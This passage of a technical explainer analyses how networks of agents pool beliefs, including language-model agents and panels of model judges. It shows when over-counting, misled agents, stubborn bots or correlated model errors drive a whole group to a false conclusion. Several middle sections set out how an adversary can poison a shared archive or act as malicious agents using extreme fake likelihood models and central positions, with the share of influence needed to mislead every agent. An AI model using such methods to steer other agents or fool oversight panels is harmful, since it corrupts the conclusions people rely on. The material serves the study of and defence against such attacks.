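The requirement that weights sum to one looks like a technicality, but a group that violates it can become certain of something false from honest evidence. Take two agents that hold the same belief. Each treats the other's belief as separate evidence and adds the other's log-odds to its own at full weight, so their shared log-odds double. Both then read the same new document:

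x(t+1) = 2x(t) + e(t+1).

After t rounds, the first document has a weight of 2^(t−1), and each later document has half the weight of the one before it, down to 1 for the latest. The later weights add up to 2^(t−1) − 1, one less than the first weight. If every document moves the log-odds by the same amount, as with the 60 percent source, the first document alone determines which state the agents favour.

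If the first document is wrong, the shared log-odds drop to −0.405. If the second is right, doubling gives −0.811 and the new document brings the log-odds back to −0.405. They stay there until the next wrong document, which takes them to −1.216. From there, even an unbroken series of right documents leads to −2.03, −3.65 and −6.89. The agents therefore have a 40 percent chance of becoming permanently certain of the false state, which is the chance that the first document is wrong. If the two agents had separate sources, the first round in which their signals agreed would determine which state they became certain of, and the chance of permanent error would be 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31 percent. Either agent alone would have learned the truth with probability one.

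Theorem 6 of Molavi and colleagues covers a broad class of rules, in which the pooled odds between two states depend on some increasing function of the neighbours' beliefs in each. What matters is the function's *degree of homogeneity*: if doubling every input multiplies the output by 2^k, the degree is k. For log-linear pooling, k is simply the sum of the weights. The theorem has two parts:

- If k is above 1, all agents mislearn with positive probability.
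- If k is below 1, all agents remain uncertain forever, with probability one.

Departures from 1 much smaller than doubling also cause errors. If k is 1.1, a group that reads one document per round from the 60 percent source becomes certain of the false state about 18 percent of the time. If k is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, old evidence fades by 9 percent each round. The log-odds then never exceed 4.46, a belief of 0.989, and they average 0.89, a belief of 0.71. In any late round, this group has the same 18 percent chance of favouring the false state, because the two sums contain the same series of weights in opposite order. The error is permanent only when the group over-counts, since a group that under-counts will change its mind again.

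Agents over-count shared evidence when they treat every neighbour as an independent source. Levy and Razin (2018), in *Information diffusion in networks with the Bayesian Peer Influence heuristic*, use a rule of this kind to analyse what happens when people overlook correlations. The rule agrees with Bayes' rule whenever the neighbours' information is independent. Molavi and colleagues point out that it is log-linear pooling with every weight equal to 1.

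Adding up log-odds can give the correct belief after one exchange but not after later ones. Suppose the ten agents with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1 all hear one another, and each adds up all ten log-odds, including its own. After the first exchange, each agent has log-odds of −1.15 and a belief of 0.24, as Bayes' rule requires. In the second exchange, each agent adds up ten copies of −1.15. The log-odds become −11.5 and the belief in the true state drops to about 0.00001, although no agent has read anything new.

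Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan analyse this process for any strongly connected network in which agents also keep their own beliefs. After t rounds, agent i's belief contains as many copies of agent j's signal as there are t-step routes from j to i. Beliefs eventually concentrate on the state with the highest likelihood after each agent's evidence is weighted in proportion to its centrality. For the ten agents, that is the state that log-linear pooling favoured only slightly, with probability 0.53, and over-counting the signals makes the agents certain of it.

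Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Learning without Recall*, study the same mistake when new signals keep arriving. Each agent first correctly combines one signal of its own with its neighbours' first beliefs, which rest on separate evidence. It then repeats this calculation in every later round, as if each neighbour had just started from its prior and read a single document. An agent's earlier belief affects its new one only by influencing what its neighbours report back.

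If all agents start with equal beliefs in every state, each round multiplies the group's centrality-weighted log-odds by the network's *spectral radius*, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who hears whom. When every agent hears the same number of others, the spectral radius is that number. Three agents that all hear one another have a spectral radius of 2, so their log-odds double, as in the example above. If each has its own source that is right 60 percent of the time, the three become certain of the false state 27 percent of the time. That is better than 40 percent because three first signals together are less likely to mislead than one, but each agent would still have done better alone.

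Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that no agent on a strongly connected network can be sure of learning the truth in this way unless the spectral radius is 1. The only such network is a ring in which each agent hears exactly one other. Each agent in the ring adopts its neighbour's belief and adds its own latest signal, so no agent counts a document twice. For other networks, they describe a method in which each agent listens to one randomly chosen neighbour in each round. All agents then learn the truth, at a rate that is an average of their evidence, weighted by how often they hear one another. This works because an agent no longer adds up reports that share the same history.

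### Following the boldest or the most doubtful neighbour

Even a rule whose weights sum to one can fail if it differs too much from averaging log-odds. One family of rules raises each neighbour's belief in a state to some power r, takes the weighted average, takes the r-th root, and rescales the results to sum to one. Linear pooling has r = 1, *harmonic pooling* has r = −1, and log-linear pooling is the limit as r approaches 0. For each state, a positive r gives more influence to the neighbours most convinced of it, and a negative r gives more to those who most doubt it.

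Molavi and colleagues measure this tendency by a rule's *logarithmic curvature*, which equals r for these rules. Their Theorem 7 shows that, under unanimous rules, all agents learn the truth with probability one if the curvature stays between −1 and 1. Outside this range, learning fails for some networks and signals. All agents can mislearn if the curvature is below −1, and they can be almost certain never to learn the truth if it is above 1.

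A small example shows how this happens. Let everyone hear everyone, and let only one agent have an informative source, which is right 60 percent of the time. Everyone gives that agent a tenth of the weight. The table shows the average change in the group's log-odds per round once the group is nearly certain:

| r | Nearly certain of the true state | Nearly certain of the false state |
|---|---|---|
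| 2 | −0.0064 | +0.0239 |
| 1 (linear) | +0.0008 | +0.0157 |
| 0 (log-linear) | +0.0081 | +0.0081 |
| −1 (harmonic) | +0.0157 | +0.0008 |
| −2 | +0.0239 | −0.0064 |

For r from −1 to 1, the log-odds rise in both situations. With r = 2, they fall when the group is close to the truth, because the rule gives the most weight to whoever has the highest belief in the false state. A wrong signal raises the informed agent's belief in that state above everyone else's, so that agent gets the most weight. A right signal lowers the informed agent's belief in it, so the others, whose beliefs haven't changed, get more weight. Wrong signals therefore affect the group more than right ones, and it never settles on the truth.

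With r = −2, the danger arises instead when the group is nearly certain of the false state. The pooling rule then favours whoever has the lowest belief in the true state, so the group largely ignores the right signals that could correct it, and an unlucky start can become permanent. In both cases the informed agent reads its evidence correctly and that evidence is positive on average, but the pooling rule reverses its effect.

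Agents in real groups rarely all use the same rule. Under the October 2026 extension by Oukaci and colleagues, every agent still learns the truth with probability one, even if one pools linearly, its neighbour pools harmonically, and they later swap rules. The proof requires only that each rule meets the earlier conditions: an agent grows more confident in a state when a neighbour does, the weights sum to one, and the curvature stays between −1 and 1.

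Oukaci and colleagues also show that any such rule is equivalent to log-linear pooling with weights that shift as the beliefs change. Linear pooling, for example, is equivalent to log-linear pooling that gives more weight to the neighbours currently most convinced of a state. The weights still sum to one in every round, so the shifts never cause over-counting that leads to permanent error.

A simulation illustrates the result with a committee of six that assesses whether a project is viable. Two engineers can recognise technical failings, two economists can recognise excessive costs, and two managers have weak evidence about both. In one version, the engineers pool harmonically, the economists log-linearly and the managers linearly, until all six switch to harmonic pooling at a meeting in round 10. A second version omits the meeting, and in two others everyone starts with log-linear pooling.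 Over 300 runs of each, the average belief in the true state approached 1 in all four versions, but faster when the committee met.

The meeting helped because harmonic pooling lets each member follow whichever colleague can best rule out a given false state, not because it added evidence. An engineer's average evidence against a technical failing is 0.339 per round, an economist's is zero and a manager's is 0.020. Log-linear pooling with equal centralities averages these to 0.12. In the simulation, members pay less attention to one another over time, and under that condition harmonic pooling reaches at least the engineers' 0.339. With linear pooling and the same fading attention, one member without evidence is enough to keep everyone's log-odds from growing in proportion to time.

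The extension keeps most of the older restrictions. The network must be fixed and strongly connected, although agents may change how much they listen to their neighbours. If attention to others fades, it must fade more slowly than 1/t. Signals must be independent across rounds and across agents. Oukaci and colleagues suspect that learning does not depend on independence across agents, which their proof uses only once.

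The schedule of rules must also be fixed in advance. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that changes its rule in response to events, for example by trusting a neighbour more because the neighbour's latest report sounded convincing. This is a substantial gap for language-model agents, which read one another's arguments and can decide in each round whom to believe.

Oukaci and colleagues leave open whether their results hold if agents' likelihood models are wrong. They warn that a group that defers to its least informed members could amplify the errors of someone who is misinformed or manipulative.

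## When misleading signals defeat the whole network

Under log-linear pooling, every agent's log-odds in favor of the truth grow in the long run at a rate equal to the centrality-weighted sum of the agents' average evidence. When all agents read their evidence correctly, no term in that sum is negative. A misled agent's term is negative, and if the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, every agent ends up believing something false.

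### The threshold

Only one step of the earlier derivation changes. Agent i still turns each signal into evidence with its own likelihood model ℓᵢ, but the signals now arrive with frequencies fᵢ that need not match the model under any state. The agent's average evidence is

aᵢ = sum over signals s of fᵢ(s) × log [ ℓᵢ(s | true) / ℓᵢ(s | false) ].

The law of large numbers applies as before if these frequencies stay the same, signals are independent from round to round, and no agent treats a signal that can occur as impossible. On a strongly connected network where at least one agent gives some weight to itself, every agent's log-odds then grow at the rate

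c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ.

- If this sum is positive, all agents learn the truth with probability one.
- If it is negative, all agents become certain of the false state with probability one.

If the sum is exactly zero, the log-odds swing back and forth forever. All agents share the same rate, so they never split into a group that is right and a group that is wrong. When the network converges on the false state, an agent whose documents are all genuine becomes as certain of that state as the agents whose documents a forger replaced.

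Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues gave this condition for two states in *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks* (2020) and proved it in a longer paper, *Deception in Social Learning* (2021). *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) describes a lone agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly but becomes certain of the wrong state because it takes the most common signal as evidence for that state. The error therefore doesn't come from the shortcut of averaging beliefs.

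As noted earlier, forged documents and a wrong likelihood model enter the sum in the same way. For example, the laboratory agent's average evidence is −0.20 when a forger has reduced the share of logs that report contamination from 80 to 50 percent. Another agent reads only genuine logs but has too much faith in laboratories. It expects 98 percent of logs to report contamination if the spill reached the reservoir, and 60 percent if it did not. The true share of 80 percent lies between the two, but each denial counts heavily against the spill:

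0.8 × 0.491 − 0.2 × 2.996 = −0.21.

The two agents do nearly the same damage when they are equally central, but checking documents for forgery would reveal the cause in only one case.

### How few misled agents are enough

Suppose all agents have equal centrality and honest sources are right 60 percent of the time. An honest agent's average evidence is then 0.081, as calculated earlier. If misled agents also assume their sources are right 60 percent of the time, but those sources are wrong 60 percent of the time, their average evidence is −0.081. The sum across all agents reaches zero when half of them are misled.

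Far fewer are enough if the misled agents are more confident. Let them trust their sources as 90 percent accurate when those sources are wrong 90 percent of the time. Each signal moves their log-odds by 2.197, so their average evidence is

0.1 × 2.197 − 0.9 × 2.197 = −1.758.

If f is the share of misled agents, the sum is zero when

(1 − f) × 0.081 = f × 1.758,

which gives f = 0.044. About 4.4 percent of the agents can therefore mislead everyone else. In a network of 100, five are enough and four are not.

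One such agent cancels the evidence of almost 22 honest ones. Part of this comes from confidence, since each of its signals counts 5.4 times as much. The rest comes from consistency. An honest source is right only 20 percentage points more often than it is wrong, while the misleading source is wrong 80 points more often than it is right, which is four times the margin. The table separates the two effects:

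| Accuracy the misled agents assume | How often their source is wrong | Average evidence | Share needed to mislead the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | −0.081 | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | −0.324 | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | −0.439 | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | −1.758 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 90% | −3.676 | 2.2% |

The threshold is higher when honest sources are more accurate. If they were right 80 percent of the time, and their readers knew it, the threshold would rise from 4.4 percent to 32 percent.

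Close to the threshold, the group takes a long time to reach certainty. With five misled agents among 100, the log-odds of the true state fall by 0.011 in an average round, so a group that starts with a belief of 0.5 in the true state needs about 420 rounds to fall to 0.01. After 15 rounds its belief would typically be 0.46, whereas an entirely honest group would have reached 0.77. In a short exchange, then, the misled agents mainly prevent the others from learning, and it takes many more rounds for them to convince the others of something false.

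### Influence in place of numbers

When centralities differ, the 4.4 percent refers to the misled agents' share of total centrality. In a network of 100 agents where one coordinator exchanges beliefs with everyone and the others hear only the coordinator, equal weights give the coordinator 33.6 percent of the centrality and every other agent 0.67 percent. Seven of the other agents would have to be misled as in the 90 percent case to defeat the network. Misleading the coordinator alone would be enough, even with much weaker evidence, such as a source it trusts as 60 percent accurate that is wrong 70 percent of the time.

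In the earlier example of three reservoir agents, the laboratory agent has a centrality of 0.1 and average evidence of 0.335, and the press agent has a centrality of 0.7. The press agent had no evidence in that example, so it only slowed the others down. If its average evidence instead falls below −0.048, about a seventh the size of the laboratory agent's, all three become certain that the spill never reached the reservoir.

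An agent with low centrality can still mislead the whole network if no other agent has informative evidence. Suppose the press and hospital agents have uninformative documents, and a forger replaces enough laboratory logs to bring the laboratory agent's average evidence to −0.20. The sum is then 0.1 × (−0.20) = −0.02, so the laboratory agent misleads the network with only a tenth of the influence. The hospital agent could prevent this if its average evidence were above 0.10.

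### An adversary that follows the pooling rule

Ntemos and colleagues ask what an attacker could achieve without sending arbitrary reports. Their malicious agents receive genuine signals but interpret them through a fake likelihood model. They blend in because they pool beliefs like everyone else. The same mathematics covers an honest agent whose likelihood model an outsider has corrupted. The attackers don't know the true state, and they want the network to be wrong whichever state is true.

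An attacker with uninformative signals can't mislead the network in both states. Its signals have the same distribution in both, so any fake model pushes the network in the same direction in both, which is the right direction in one of them. But a single attacker with informative signals can mislead the network in both states, even if its centrality is small. It needs to know how much centrality-weighted evidence the honest agents have under each state. It must also be free to treat some signals as extremely improbable, and the less influence it has, the more extreme its model must be.

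That last requirement matters in practice, as the simulations in the paper show. Four of 15 agents are malicious, and all 15 have equally accurate sources. The attackers, who here know nothing about the network, treat each signal as strong evidence for the state it actually counts against. No model may assign a signal a probability below 0.005, so one signal can move an attacker's log-odds by at most 5.29. When sources are 80 percent accurate, an honest agent's log-odds move by 1.39 per signal. The attackers are wrong exactly as often as the honest agents are right, so the attackers need a centrality share of

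1.39 / (1.39 + 5.29) = 21 percent.

At 90 percent accuracy the figure is 29 percent. Four attackers among 15 agents would have 27 percent of the total centrality if all agents were equally central. On a randomly generated network, the agents became certain of the false state at 80 percent accuracy and learned the truth at 90 percent. The researchers then rearranged the agents into a star with an attacker at the centre. This gave the attackers 49 percent of the centrality, and the network failed at 90 percent accuracy too.

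Lowering the minimum probability from 0.005 to 0.00001 reduces the required share at 90 percent accuracy to 16 percent, and the random network then failed as well. Attackers that chose their fake models at random never misled it. The network switched from the truth to the false state where the theory predicted, across a range of accuracies and centralities. The simulations satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so this agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real agents behave this way.

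### More than two possible answers

With several states, the agents in effect score each one by how badly it fits everyone's signals:

misfit(state) = sum over i of cᵢ × D(fᵢ ‖ ℓᵢ(state)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of signals agent i actually receives and the distribution its model predicts for that state. Beliefs concentrate on the state with the smallest misfit. The earlier sum equals the false state's misfit minus the true state's, so the agents learn the truth only if the sum is positive for every false state.

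Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, prove this for networks in which all agents have equal influence. The links may change over time, as long as information keeps reaching everyone, and agents may go some rounds without a signal. No state has to fit the data exactly, and different agents' evidence may favour different states. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove a version for unequal influence in a model where agents also exchange their interpretations of the evidence.

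In an example from Nedić and colleagues, two agents receive numerical readings with normally distributed errors of variance 1. Agent 1's readings average 1 and agent 2's average 2. Neither agent's model predicts these averages under any of the three states. For readings of this kind, the divergence is half the squared difference between the actual and the predicted average:

| State | Agent 1 predicts | Agent 2 predicts | Misfit for agent 1 | Misfit for agent 2 | Total |
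|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Agent 1 alone can't choose between A and B, and agent 2 alone can't choose between B and C. Together they become certain of B. This is useful if B is true and the models are slightly wrong, but the theorem guarantees only that the network converges on the best-fitting state. Nedić and colleagues also prove that belief in every other state eventually shrinks exponentially, including belief in the true state if misleading evidence has made it fit worse.

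A third state can also make a network easier to mislead. Matta, Bordignon and colleagues (2019) analyse a case in *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs* that can be adapted to the reservoir. The chemical's concentration may be low, medium or high, and the agents expect readings that average −1, 0 or 1 respectively on some scale. The true concentration is low. Honest agents' readings average −1, while those of misled agents, who hold a share u of the centrality, average 1. The misfits are 2u for low, 0.5 for medium and 2(1 − u) for high.

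If low and high were the only possible concentrations, the misled agents would need half the centrality to stop the network from learning the truth. With medium also possible, they need just over a quarter. When their share is between 25 and 75 percent, every agent becomes certain that the concentration is medium, although no agent's readings point to that answer. An observer could easily mistake this for a sensible compromise.

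### Agents that influence others but don't listen

A network with a stubborn agent is not strongly connected, so the threshold no longer applies in its simple form. The effect on the other agents depends on whether the stubborn agent's conviction keeps growing.

Suppose first that it never changes. Each of the other agents gives weight w to a stubborn agent with fixed log-odds s, and the rest of its weight to itself and its honest neighbours. In each round, pooling closes a fraction w of the gap between the honest agents and the stubborn one, while new evidence widens the gap by the honest agents' average evidence a. These balance when the honest agents' log-odds are

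s + a/w.

Suppose the stubborn agent always reports a belief of 0.01 in the true state, or log-odds of −4.6, and the others give it a tenth of their weight. If they all have genuine laboratory logs, with average evidence of 0.335, their log-odds fluctuate around −1.2, a belief of 0.22. If they halve the stubborn agent's weight, that belief rises to 0.89. They never become certain of either state, because old evidence fades each round by a fraction equal to the stubborn agent's weight. Adding honest agents reduces the fluctuations but doesn't change the average. The exception is a stubborn agent that reports exactly zero, because log-linear pooling spreads its zero to everyone immediately.

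Now suppose the stubborn agent's log-odds fall by a fixed amount each round, as if it kept finding new evidence for the false state. However little weight the others give it, their log-odds eventually fall at the same rate. Their own evidence only keeps their log-odds a fixed distance above the stubborn agent's. In one example, the honest agents' sources are right 60 percent of the time, they give the stubborn agent 1 percent of their weight, and all agents start at a belief of 0.5. The stubborn agent's log-odds fall by 0.081 per round, as fast as honest evidence would raise them. In an average run, the honest agents' belief in the true state climbs to 0.93 around round 70, then falls below 0.5 around round 160 and below 0.01 around round 240.

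*Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (Vial and Subramanian, 2019) proves that agents can "forget" the truth in this way on large random networks. The agents estimate a number between 0 and 1 by tallying evidence for and against, and averaging their tallies with their neighbours'. The stubborn agents, which represent bots that spread fake news, report only evidence against, and their tallies grow as fast as any honest agent's could.

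The outcome depends on the number of rounds T multiplied by the density of bots, which is roughly their share among the accounts an agent listens to. When this product is close to zero, a typical agent's estimate is close to the truth. As the product grows, the estimate falls toward zero, the value the bots promote. If agents give half their weight to the accounts they listen to, the estimate is 98 percent of the true value for a product of 0.1, 79 percent for a product of 1, and 20 percent for a product of 10. The estimate falls because, when an opinion is traced back from agent to agent, the chance of not meeting a bot shrinks with every step, and more rounds mean more steps. Halving the density of bots therefore only doubles the number of rounds before the estimate falls to a given level.

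The same effect arises when a whole group is closed to outside influence, as when media outlets inform an audience they don't listen to. Matta and colleagues call such networks weakly connected and divide them into sending and receiving agents. Under log-linear pooling, each receiving agent becomes certain of the state that best fits the sending agents' signals, with each sender weighted by its total influence on that receiver along all paths. The receiver's own signals don't affect the final result, for the same reason that honest evidence shifted beliefs by only a fixed amount in the earlier case. Matta and colleagues call this "mind control", though it can lead receivers to the truth if the senders are well informed.

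Receiving agents can also end up certain of different states, which is impossible on a strongly connected network. In one simulation with the three-state model, two sending groups each promoted a different extreme state, and one group was three times as large as the other. Three receiving agents adopted the larger group's state. Another received only 64.5 percent of its influence from that group, short of the 75 percent required to adopt its state, and became certain of the middle state.

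Linear pooling gives a milder result on these networks. According to *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs* (2016), the senders still completely determine the receiving agents' beliefs, but a receiver may divide its belief among the states that different senders believe are true. A receiver that hears from two disagreeing groups can therefore remain undecided, and its divided belief shows this.

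### Why linear pooling has a different threshold

Linear pooling responds differently to misled agents on strongly connected networks too. It is equivalent to log-linear pooling with weights that shift as beliefs change, so it has no fixed centralities by which to weight the average evidence. More importantly, rare large movements have much more effect when agents average probabilities than when they average log-odds.

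Return to the honest agents with 60 percent sources and the misled agents with the 90 percent error, and suppose that a very large group is nearly certain of the truth. Each agent reads a signal and everyone then averages all the beliefs. An honest agent's small remaining belief in the false state is multiplied by 2/3 or by 3/2, and the expected factor is exactly 1. For a misled agent it is

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1/9 = 8.1.

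Any share of misled agents, however small, therefore makes the average belief in the false state grow again. But the group can't become certain of the false state either. When it is close to that point, the expected factor for the belief in the *true* state is 1.17 for honest agents and 1 for misled ones, so that belief recovers. The group settles in between:

| Share of misled agents | Log-linear pooling | Linear pooling: belief in the true state |
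|---|---|---|
| 1% | certain of the truth | about 0.82 |
| 4% | certain of the truth | about 0.59 |
| 5% | certain of the false state | about 0.54 |
| 20% | certain of the false state | about 0.15 |

Linear pooling has no sudden switch at 4.4 percent. It leaves the network uncertain even when few agents are misled, but it also keeps the network from becoming certain of a wrong answer when more are. It is preferable if a confident error would do more harm than an undecided answer.

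Linear pooling can also fail when every agent would learn the truth alone. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2019) studies agents whose sources are right 80 percent of the time. It calls agents that assume 60 percent accuracy "conservative" and proves that a network of them learns the truth. Agents that assume 90 percent are "radical". Their signals still favor the truth, with an average log-likelihood ratio of 1.32, so log-linear pooling would lead them to it quickly. But when radical agents are nearly certain of the truth, each new signal multiplies their belief in the false state by an average of 0.8 × 1/9 + 0.2 × 9 = 1.89, so that belief tends to grow. In simulations of 100 radical agents that pooled linearly, the group never settled on the truth.

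Liu and colleagues state that this happens on every strongly connected network, but their proof shows only that belief in the truth falls in expectation once the agents are nearly certain. The same is true of a radical agent on its own, yet that agent learns the truth because its frequent progress outweighs its rare large setbacks. The expected fall determines the outcome when many agents average their beliefs, because in each round some of them have just had a setback, which lowers their neighbors' belief in the truth too. Two radical agents that give each other very little weight form a strongly connected network and can still learn the truth.

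Agents with a correct likelihood model are exactly on the border between conservative and radical. For the laboratory agent with genuine logs, the expected factor is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. If a forger replaces a tenth of the logs with denials, the factor rises to 1.2, although the average evidence is still positive, at 0.19. A large group of such agents would learn the truth under log-linear pooling but remain uncertain under linear pooling.

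### When connection helps

When the sum is positive, the network corrects misled agents who would have been wrong on their own. With four misled agents among 100, log-linear pooling brings all four to the truth, but the other 96 learn about 11 times more slowly than they would without the four. With five misled agents, the network instead makes the other 95 wrong, though they would have been right without it.

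Connected agents therefore all end up right or all end up wrong, whereas agents working alone end up wrong only if they are misled themselves. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5 percent chance of being misled, independently of the rest. If they work alone, an average of five become certain of the false state. If they are connected and the misled ones have the 90 percent error, all 100 end up wrong when five or more are misled, which has a 56 percent chance of happening. If each agent's chance of being misled is 1 percent, the chance that all 100 end up wrong is only 0.3 percent, so each agent is better off connected than facing the 1 percent risk alone.

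The comparison changes substantially if misled agents trust their sources no more than honest agents do. Even if those sources are wrong 90 percent of the time, more than a fifth of the agents would have to be misled for the group to reach the wrong answer. That almost never happens when the rate of misled agents is 5 percent, so pooling corrects almost every error. How strongly misled agents trust their sources may therefore matter more than how many misled agents there are. This is one reason for designers to limit how much a single document can change an agent's beliefs, whether or not they also try to detect or filter bad reports.

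Under linear pooling, a misled agent can learn the truth only if it also gives enough weight to its neighbours' beliefs. Liu and colleagues simulate 90 conservative agents and 10 that treat an 80 percent accurate source as if it were right 40 percent of the time, and so read its signals backwards. When all agents gave themselves a weight of 0.1 or 0.5, the 10 learned the truth from the majority. When self-weights were high enough, the network stayed uncertain. A short calculation gives the limit. If a misled agent's neighbours are all certain of the truth, averaging multiplies its belief in the false state by its self-weight each round, while its own signals raise the logarithm of that belief by 0.243 on average. The agent recovers only if its self-weight is below e^(−0.243), or about 0.78.

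The 56 percent and 0.3 percent figures depend on agents being misled independently. If a single forged document reaches many archives, or many agents share the same faulty likelihood model, the chance that a large part of the network is misled at once can be high even when the average error rate is low.

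## Errors that agents share

Agents can share errors in two ways. Their errors are *correlated* if their signals tend to be wrong in the same rounds. They have a *common bias* if every agent's average evidence is negative. More rounds help a group recover from correlated errors but make a common bias worse.

### Ten agents and one archive

Suppose ten agents share an archive, hear one another equally, start at a belief of 0.5 and trust each document as 60 percent accurate. The archive is either genuine, so that 60 percent of its documents are right, or poisoned, so that 60 percent are wrong. In each round, the agents either all open the same document or open ten different ones:

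| Archive | Documents opened per round | Average change in log-odds per round | Chance of favouring the false state after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | one, read by all ten | +0.081 | 21% |
| Genuine | ten different ones | +0.081 | 0.5% |
| Poisoned | one, read by all ten | −0.081 | 79% |
| Poisoned | ten different ones | −0.081 | 99% |

Correlation doesn't affect the average change, because the expected value of a sum is the same whether or not its terms are correlated. The 2012 theorem therefore allows signals to be correlated across agents within a round, as long as they are independent from one round to the next. Correlation can still slow learning, because ten agents that always read the same document are only as reliable as one, and need many more rounds to become as reliable as ten agents that read separate documents.

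With the poisoned archive, pooling separate documents makes the agents more reliably wrong, because it cancels out the lucky runs that might have kept the group near the truth.

Rearranging the network can't fix an error that all the agents share. The centralities are positive and sum to one, so the weighted sum of the agents' average evidence lies between the lowest and highest of those averages. If every average is negative, the sum is negative too, and giving more influence to the least misled agent only slows the group's movement towards the false state.

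If each of the ten agents instead had its own archive and only one archive was poisoned, the sum would be 0.9 × 0.081 − 0.1 × 0.081 = 0.065. All ten would learn the truth at four-fifths of the usual speed.

Separate archives don't help if the agents share a faulty likelihood model. In the earlier example of an agent that trusted laboratories too much, the average evidence from genuine logs was −0.21. Ten agents that run on the same language model could all have this fault, and then each agent's own genuine archive would mislead it. The ability of a network of AI agents to correct itself therefore depends partly on how often language models make the same mistakes.

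### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

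More accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to remove this effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does so:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would agree. The study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

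Two models can share errors more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use the other models in their sample of 38 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. After this correction, the excess agreement between two models is much smaller, at 0.167 on a scale up to 1 for the pairs whose writing is most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. They measure likeness by how well a compression program can shorten two models' texts together, after allowing for the characters the texts use. Similarity in meaning hardly predicted shared errors.

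The correction is useful for choosing between models, but it removes some of the common bias that can mislead a group, such as a wrong answer that every model tends to pick. On a benchmark of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right.

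### How many independent agents a group contains

Statisticians convert such correlations into an effective number of independent agents. If the errors of n equally accurate agents have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single agent. Independent agents would reach the same variance with only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

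Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. The study used ten open-weight judges (five small models with two prompts each) and three frontier judges (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5).

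| Group | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit as more such agents join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The frontier judges were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but pairs of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies helped little in either study. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

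Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence when agents share errors than when they err independently. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

A larger effective number doesn't guarantee better answers. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges, which doubled the panel's effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote improved from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, still below the 93.3 percent of the three frontier judges in the table.

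It is less clear why models fail together. Kohli finds that items on which people disagree explain only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. By contrast, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tests how well models judge their teammates, attributes most of the association between models' errors to shared difficulty. Both results can hold if the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones people disagree on. Copies of a single model are also far from independent. In one part of that test, when one sample from Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, the other three did too in 78 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

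These correlations are measured across many questions and don't show whether the agents' errors on any one question would cancel out. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measure the two separately. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and measured errors in orders of magnitude. Each error combines the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share, with random scatter around that average.

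The scatter was almost perfectly independent between copies of a model, as the averaging argument requires, but it made up only about 9 percent of the variance. The other 91 percent was shared error, which averaging does not reduce. Teams of 30 copies therefore reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7 percent. If the copies had not shared an error on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and even with this pattern removed, their errors were correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

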